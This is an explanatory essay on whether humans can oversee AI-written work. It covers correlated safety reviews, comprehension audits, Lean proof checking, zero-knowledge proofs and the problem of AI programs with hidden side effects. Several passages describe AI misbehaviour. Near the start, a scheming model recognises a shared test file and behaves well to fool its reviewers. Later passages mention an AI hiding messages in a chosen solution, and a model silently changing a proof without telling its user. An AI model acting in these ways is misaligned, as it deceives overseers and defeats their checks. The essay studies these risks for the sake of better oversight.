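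If m is the chance that every review would miss a scheming model, the remaining probability that this one is scheming is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

If the reviews fail independently, m is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability drops to about 0.25%.

But both reviewers used the same test questions, which an AI agent had saved in a file called "scheming_test". Suppose that 8% of scheming models would notice the name and behave well throughout, fooling both reviewers, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each review still misses 10% of scheming models, as its author reported, but the chance that both miss one is now just over 8%, and the probability that the model is scheming is about 2%.

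| Reviews that clear the model | Chance of scheming if the reviews are independent | Chance if they share the test file |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Two | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| Ten | practically zero | 2.0% |

A second review based on the same file hardly helps, and eight more add almost nothing. After two reviews, a company that counts them as independent will think its model is about eight times safer than it is, and after ten it will be far more overconfident.

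This is an interaction fault in the evidence. Someone who checked each review separately would find an honest report with a correct error rate. To find the problem, they would have to ask what happens to *both* results if the model recognizes the test, and they would think to ask that only if they knew how both reviewers had worked.

People make correlated mistakes too, but the researchers expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of a model share their training, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. Training on human approval also tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. A company could base its assessment on a few key papers, but then it has to trust whoever picked them, possibly another AI agent. It could also map which pieces of evidence depend on which, as some safety engineers do, but the map would show only the dependencies somebody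 had thought of. The researchers say that debate and other existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated results.

### How much understanding is enough?

He and colleagues leave open how much a person must understand before code goes into use. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person needs to oversee a task meaningfully. Below it, they say, oversight is "empty" because the person still has the authority to stop the AI but no longer knows when to use it.

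How much an approver needs to understand depends on the job. A developer has to know what must always be true of the program, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way, but she doesn't have to remember how to write each command. A doctor may use AI for diagnosis as long as she can list the plausible alternatives, notice contradictions and recognize when a case needs someone more senior. Lin and colleagues distinguish this kind of understanding from paying attention. An alert supervisor may see at once that something has gone wrong and still not know what to do.

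They also argue that oversight fails suddenly. While the AI is working well, it makes up for whatever its supervisor has forgotten, so nothing seems wrong until something unusual happens and she has to reconstruct what the AI did. More reliable AI may make this worse, because it gives her fewer chances to practice. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show that there is a sharp threshold. A supervisor might just as well get gradually worse, handling most unusual cases at first and fewer each year. Any threshold would then be a choice about how much risk to accept, like the pass mark in a driving test.

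### An oral exam for engineers

Bodkin and colleagues want AI laboratories to test whether staff understand the work they are responsible for. In what they call a comprehension audit, outside experts who have spent time inside the company choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, so there isn't time to cram, and question them for up to 90 minutes. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyze it or answer questions.

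How deeply they have to understand the work depends on the subject:

| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of an AI model and the root causes of its behavior |

If the team failed, it would have to stop development, and the company couldn't release anything that depends on the work until auditors verified that the team understood it. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline, which is meant to make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

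An invented example shows what the auditors are looking for. A team has built a program, mostly written by AI, that tests many versions of a model, scores them on several measures and sends the best to other teams. Every change to the program has passed automated tests and been reviewed by a colleague. The team leader describes the design well, but when an auditor asks what happens if a test stops early, the leader says that the program leaves that version out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the other versions' median score, so a version that crashed could rank first. The team fails the audit, and nobody knows whether this has happened.

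In a second example, an engineer reran a test that had given a strange result and reported only the second run. Her reason for ignoring the first run doesn't hold up, but she can explain what she did, what might have caused the problem and what she still doesn't know. She passes the audit, with advice to be more careful. The audit tests understanding, so a team can pass it with a wrong result.

### What open-source projects show

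Bodkin and colleagues analyzed public code from 224 organizations that work on AI to find out whether human attention is already declining. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Human reviewers continued to look at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026 they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, at 46% of the 2024 rate on those changes and 36% on changes with visible signs of AI. For 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell below 30%.

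Fewer comments per line may mean that reviewers paid less attention, that the code was better, or just that there was more of it. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code as in 2024. With 46% as many comments per line, that contributor would, very roughly, receive about 1.3 times as many comments in total (2.83 × 0.46). This resembles the finding by He and colleagues that people reviewed somewhat more than before while the amount of code grew much faster. Bodkin and colleagues describe their figures as only suggestive and recommend using them to decide which teams to audit.

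### Would an audit catch the double dose?

Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits for AI laboratories, but the infusion pump is a good test of their standard. A team passes if, for each important question, at least one member can give an adequate answer, so no one person has to understand everything.

Suppose the auditors question the three pump reviewers about one part at a time. Each reviewer can explain her own part, so the team passes even though the pump is faulty.

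That would be a poor audit, because the grading rules also cover how components interact. If an auditor asks what happens to the next dose when a nurse sets the clock back, at least one of the three must be able to answer, and none can. Since they are in the same room, they may well work it out together within a minute, as they did in the version of the case where they met before the release. They should probably still fail under the rules, because auditors are supposed to weigh what the team understood when it approved the work. Either way, the hospital learns about the double dose and stops the release.

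So an auditor applying the standard can catch the fault, but only by asking the right question. The auditor could improve the odds by asking, for every part, what else uses its output. The clock reviewer wouldn't know, and her failure to answer would lead the auditor to the dose calculation. This works well for three parts, but a 90-minute meeting has time for only 45 two-minute questions, and software with a thousand parts would need far more. The auditors would have to know the software well enough to guess where the trouble is, which means they would need much of the understanding themselves.

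The auditors would also have to choose the pump to audit. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Those audits would very likely reveal that the company has a problem, but if it has 500 projects, 17 random audits have only a 3.4% chance of including any particular one. Auditors can also pick projects that look risky, and a machine that injects painkillers would presumably be among the first they picked.

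### Cost and feasibility

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting training and setting up access. A company that spends billions on research could easily afford this. Finding the auditors would be harder, since they need to be as expert as the people they question, and few such experts work outside the laboratories.

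The estimate leaves out what is probably the largest cost, the time staff would need to understand their work well enough to pass. If engineers produce eight times as much code because they no longer read most of it, making them read it could erase much of the gain. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to counter that kind of speed. A laboratory in a close race would have strong reasons to prefer lenient auditors, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the audits would work best if governments made them compulsory and didn't let companies choose their auditors.

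Another objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI models, so nobody could pass the exam. The third tier deals with this by not requiring staff to explain why a model behaves as it does. That makes the exam passable, but it leaves out the question that matters most for the safety of the model itself, so a team could get full marks without knowing whether its model is scheming.

It is also debatable whether people should have to answer without AI. The airline pilots that Hutchins observed would do badly if an examiner took away their card and asked for the landing speeds, yet they and their equipment handled those speeds reliably. An engineer who works well with AI might understand a program much better with it than without it. But the pilots could say what would happen if they flew too slowly, and the auditors mostly ask questions of that kind. Without the ban, an engineer could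 also get her answers from the AI during the exam, and the auditors couldn't tell whether she would notice when the AI was wrong.

No laboratory has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if a trial found no failures, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. A laboratory could test this by secretly planting a few interaction faults in work before sending it for audit, then counting how many the questioning reveals.

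## Can a check be trusted when nobody understands what was checked?

Comprehension audits assume that somebody should understand AI-written work before other people rely on it. This delays work that nobody can follow, however good it is. It also makes no difference to a patient on an infusion pump whether anyone understands the pump's software, as long as she gets the right dose.

Understanding isn't a very reliable safeguard either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Mathematicians read it and accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. If overseers have a check that fails less often than expert readers do, they seem to have little reason to insist on understanding as well. This argument is strongest in mathematics, where such a check exists.

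### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can check. Someone first states the theorem formally, using definitions built on a few basic axioms. Then a person or an AI system supplies a proof, which may come from insight, luck or days of running a model. Lean turns the proof into many small steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules.

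One of these rules lets anyone who has proved both p and "if p then q" conclude q. The kernel compares the p in one line with the p in the other and rejects the proof if they differ. This check doesn't depend on what p means, because the kernel, like the man in Searle's room, uses only the shapes of the symbols.

Confidence in the theorem then depends on the axioms, the computer and the kernel, which is only several thousand lines long and has been read by many people. It doesn't depend on the proof's author, so if an AI writes ten million lines of nonsense, the kernel rejects it. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but other people can write their own checkers and run the same proof through them. A long proof is as safe as a short one, because a correct kernel never accepts a bad step. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, the models needed a tiny error rate per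 move because errors add up over a million moves.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take about 200 days. Six checkers have accepted the proof and no human has read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

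Reading the proof would probably be a worse check than running it through Lean's kernel. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 expert mathematicians graded 39 AI-written solutions to research problems. They often found that a solution covered the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest step, sometimes with only the claim that it followed from "standard arguments". A tired reader might accept that, especially after ten careful pages, but the kernel has no rule that allows it. Although Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry", anyone can search for the word and reject proofs that contain it.

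### What the experts added

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as solving problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model for the basic claims about one component, and it pieced them together from all over the paper.

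She could see that the proof used a strange new recursive construction, and suspected that a more natural one might also work. She had excellent evidence that the conjecture was true, but she couldn't yet tell whether the proof would still work with the more natural construction.

A month later, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns yes-or-no questions about long random strings of 0s and 1s. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs, except perhaps on a small fraction of strings. The ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading whichever bit most affects the quantum computer's probability of answering yes, until no remaining bit matters much. This works only if there is always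 an influential bit to read next, which the theorem guarantees, as PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains. If v is the variance of the probability of answering yes and d is at most twice the number of looks the quantum computer takes, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however long the string is.

When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He writes that he believes it anyway because it has a Lean certificate and because experts have gone through it and understood it.

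The experts' reading adds little to the certificate's evidence that the theorem is true, but it made the proof easier to understand. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide the argument into four main steps, connect each to earlier work, and include a simple proof for a variant of one of them. They also chose to prove a weaker bound than the original because it brings out the key ideas. To do this, they had to know which details the argument needs and which only improve the bound, a distinction the kernel doesn't make.

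This kind of understanding helps people apply an idea to a new problem, but PSI's system did this too, improving the result twice while working on related problems. The experts also used Anthropic's public models to understand the proof, so those models may have done some of the explaining.

Aaronson could correct a mistake about what the proof implied without understanding the proof, because he understood the theorem. A computer scientist had told 137,000 followers that the proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". That was wrong, because Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers, exploits a repeating pattern, and a theorem about random strings doesn't affect it. Understanding what a theorem states is usually enough for someone who only wants to use the result.

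### Convinced without learning why

In the 1980s, cryptographers invented a kind of proof that convinces people of a claim and deliberately teaches them nothing else. They call it a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose Peggy says that she can color a certain map with only three colors so that no two neighboring countries match. Some maps allow this and others don't. Victor wants to be sure that she can, but she doesn't want to show him how. They can do the following:

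1. Peggy swaps her three colors at random, so that, for example, all the red countries become green, the green ones blue and the blue ones red. She colors the map in private and covers every country with a sticker.
2. Victor chooses any border on the map.
3. Peggy removes the stickers from the two countries on either side, and Victor checks that their colors differ.
4. They start again with a fresh map and a new random swap.

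If Peggy is lying, at least one border on every map she prepares has a fault. On a map with 100 borders, Victor therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round. The chance that she gets through every round uncaught is at most about 0.004% for 1,000 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and about two in a billion for 2,000.

In each round, Victor sees only two different colors, picked at random. He can't combine what he sees in different rounds, because the colors change each time. He could have written a similar record at home by choosing borders and making up two different colors for each. The rounds convince him only because he chose each border *after* Peggy had covered the map. Computers do this with encryption instead of stickers.

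Victor ends up with better evidence than most reviewers ever get, but it gives him no understanding of the coloring. He can't color the map himself or explain why three colors are enough. If two distant countries came to share a border, he would have no idea whether three colors would still be enough, while Peggy might see at once from her map that they would.

People are starting to use such proofs on AI. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on short cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. A customer could use one to confirm that a middleman hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but the proof would be equally valid if the response were wrong.

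### An old dispute about maps

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced the first correct proof of the four color theorem. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and had a computer go through them. This started an argument about whether mathematicians should accept a proof that no person can check.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what "proof" meant. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go over all of it and be convinced. Nobody could do that with this proof, so anyone who believed the theorem was relying on the computer and its program, much as a physicist relies on the equipment in an experiment.

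Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability affects how people check proofs, not whether something is a proof. On his view, a proof too long for anyone to read is still a proof, but people need another way to check it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that long hand calculations also rest on assumptions about the world, such as that the person doing them hasn't miscopied a digit. They therefore saw nothing fundamentally new in using a computer.

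Tymoczko seems right that confidence in the theorem is partly confidence in a machine. But the machine's error rate is what matters to an overseer, and machines have a good record compared with people. Kempe's proof was wrong even though it was surveyable. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four color proof for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Coq checked the parts that people had done by hand as well as the computer's part. Mathematicians could then rely on Coq's kernel, which had already checked many other theorems, instead of a program written for this one.

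Gonthier's work didn't satisfy people who wanted to know why four colors are enough, because a better check can't provide that explanation.

### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel can confirm that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a more serious worry than bugs in Lean. Novaknown reports that about 38 (13%) of the 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

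So somebody has to understand the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis this is manageable, because the statement is short and mathematicians have known for over 160 years what it should say. Nobody has to read the 17.4 million lines as long as careful people read the statement and the definitions it uses.

The certificate also doesn't cover any explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a user gives an AI model a bad proof of a true theorem and asks the model to translate it into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct ones without telling the user, and Lean accepted the result. Someone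 who saw only the certificate could easily believe that Lean had accepted the bad proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't check the paper's own argument, though they don't say the paper is wrong. A mathematician who reads the paper to find out why the theorem holds still has to check that argument in the ordinary way.

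One remedy is to check a written proof step by step, but *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that a strong prover may then get around an error by proving something slightly different. Somebody or something therefore has to judge whether each formal step matches the sentence it stands for.

### Software that can't crash

Formal verification applies the same kind of proof to software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

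The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library vast numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can find a problem only with an input it tries, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, which no team of people could have done by reading.

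The proofs establish a narrow property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each of 239 test programs finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. They cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library with no built-in check on its answers could return the wrong answer every time and still satisfy this property.

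Software for the infusion pump could satisfy it too. The pump would never crash, but it would still give the patient a second 4 mg after the clock reset. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. They rarely trigger the signals that automated tools monitor, because nobody has specified the rule in the tools.

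Suppose somebody does write down the rule that the pump must never deliver two doses within half an hour. A nurse could write it without having seen the code or thought about clocks. Claude would then try to prove that the pump obeys it and fail, and the failed attempt would probably lead to the reset. None of the three reviewers would have had to think of the interaction. This is an advantage over dividing up the review, because the rule covers the whole pump rather than any one part.

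A proof can rule out the double dose only if the mathematical model of the pump allows clock resets. If whoever built the model assumed that the clock always shows the right time, the proof would succeed and the patient would still get two doses. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the pump example supports their claim, because someone has to know that technicians change clocks.

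### Doing what you asked, and something else

Even a complete description of what a program should do may leave out what it shouldn't. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. You can easily check that it does X by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the hardware send out cellphone signals, while solving every cube just as well. You wanted a program designed to solve cubes *and nothing else*, and there is no simple test for that, because the program could be doing almost anything else as well.

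This also gives careless developers an advantage, because they can just reward an AI for solving cubes, while careful developers have to solve a new problem first. Yudkowsky thinks difficulties like this could together add two years to the development of a safe system.

A formal proof would help a little. Claude could perhaps prove that the program reads the cube, writes a list of moves and touches no other files. But the memory chips emit the signals as radio waves, and a model of a processor normally includes only instructions and memory. The proof would succeed even while the computer was transmitting, unless somebody had thought to add radio to the model.

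Sometimes you can ask for less, such as the moves that solve the cube on your desk instead of a program. A list of 20 moves can't transmit anything, and you can check it by turning the cube. The AI could still hide a message in its choice of solution, but you could prevent that by accepting only the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions. But few things people want from AI have a single acceptable answer like this.

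Yudkowsky sees exact imitation as another solution. If an AI exactly imitated a trustworthy person, its work would have only the properties that the person's work has. An imitation that merely fools a human judge gives no such assurance, because it could differ in any way the judge can't detect. Christiano agrees that exact imitation would solve the problem but doesn't think it is achievable.

His own answer has two steps. The first is to use informed oversight to catch actions with harmful side effects. The second is to look for situations in which the AI would behave especially badly, or to establish that it won't, either by proof or by understanding its internal workings well enough to tell. He considers both steps hard. Testing the output isn't enough for either step, so his proposal comes close to requiring understanding, though the overseer who understands could be an AI or a whole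 tree of people and models. A proof could replace that understanding only if somebody could first define "behave badly".

### What people can specify in advance

An overseer doesn't need to understand the work when somebody can state beforehand everything that matters about the result and a machine can test it. Theorems meet this condition, and so does some software, such as a compression program that must restore files exactly. OpenNET reports that, besides the no-crash proofs, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of one widely used compression program follows its published standard. A conference timetable also meets the condition if the organizers care only about the listed requirements.

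Most research conclusions can't be verified by a formal check alone. A computer can check the statistics in a drug trial and confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can't determine from the formal argument whether the patients in the trial resemble the ones in the hospital. Similarly, in the case of the two reviews of a possibly scheming model, a proof assistant would have confirmed the calculation without detecting that both reviews relied on the same test file.

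Economic policies are even harder to check, because people disagree about what counts as success and may change their behavior once the policy is in force. A government could prove that a tax raises a certain amount in its model of the economy, but the tax could still fail because companies found a way around it that the modelers hadn't imagined.

The same goes for machines that work in open environments, such as a robot in a home or an AI agent on the internet. Their designers can't list everything that might happen, so they can't prove that the machines will handle all of it. When something new happens, somebody has to work out what the machine will do next, and Victor couldn't answer that kind of question about his map.

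A proof can still reduce how much people have to understand. Suppose Claude proved that the pump never delivers two doses within half an hour, on the assumption that nobody changes the battery during an infusion. The reviewers could then stop worrying about the code and ask the nurses how often they do that.
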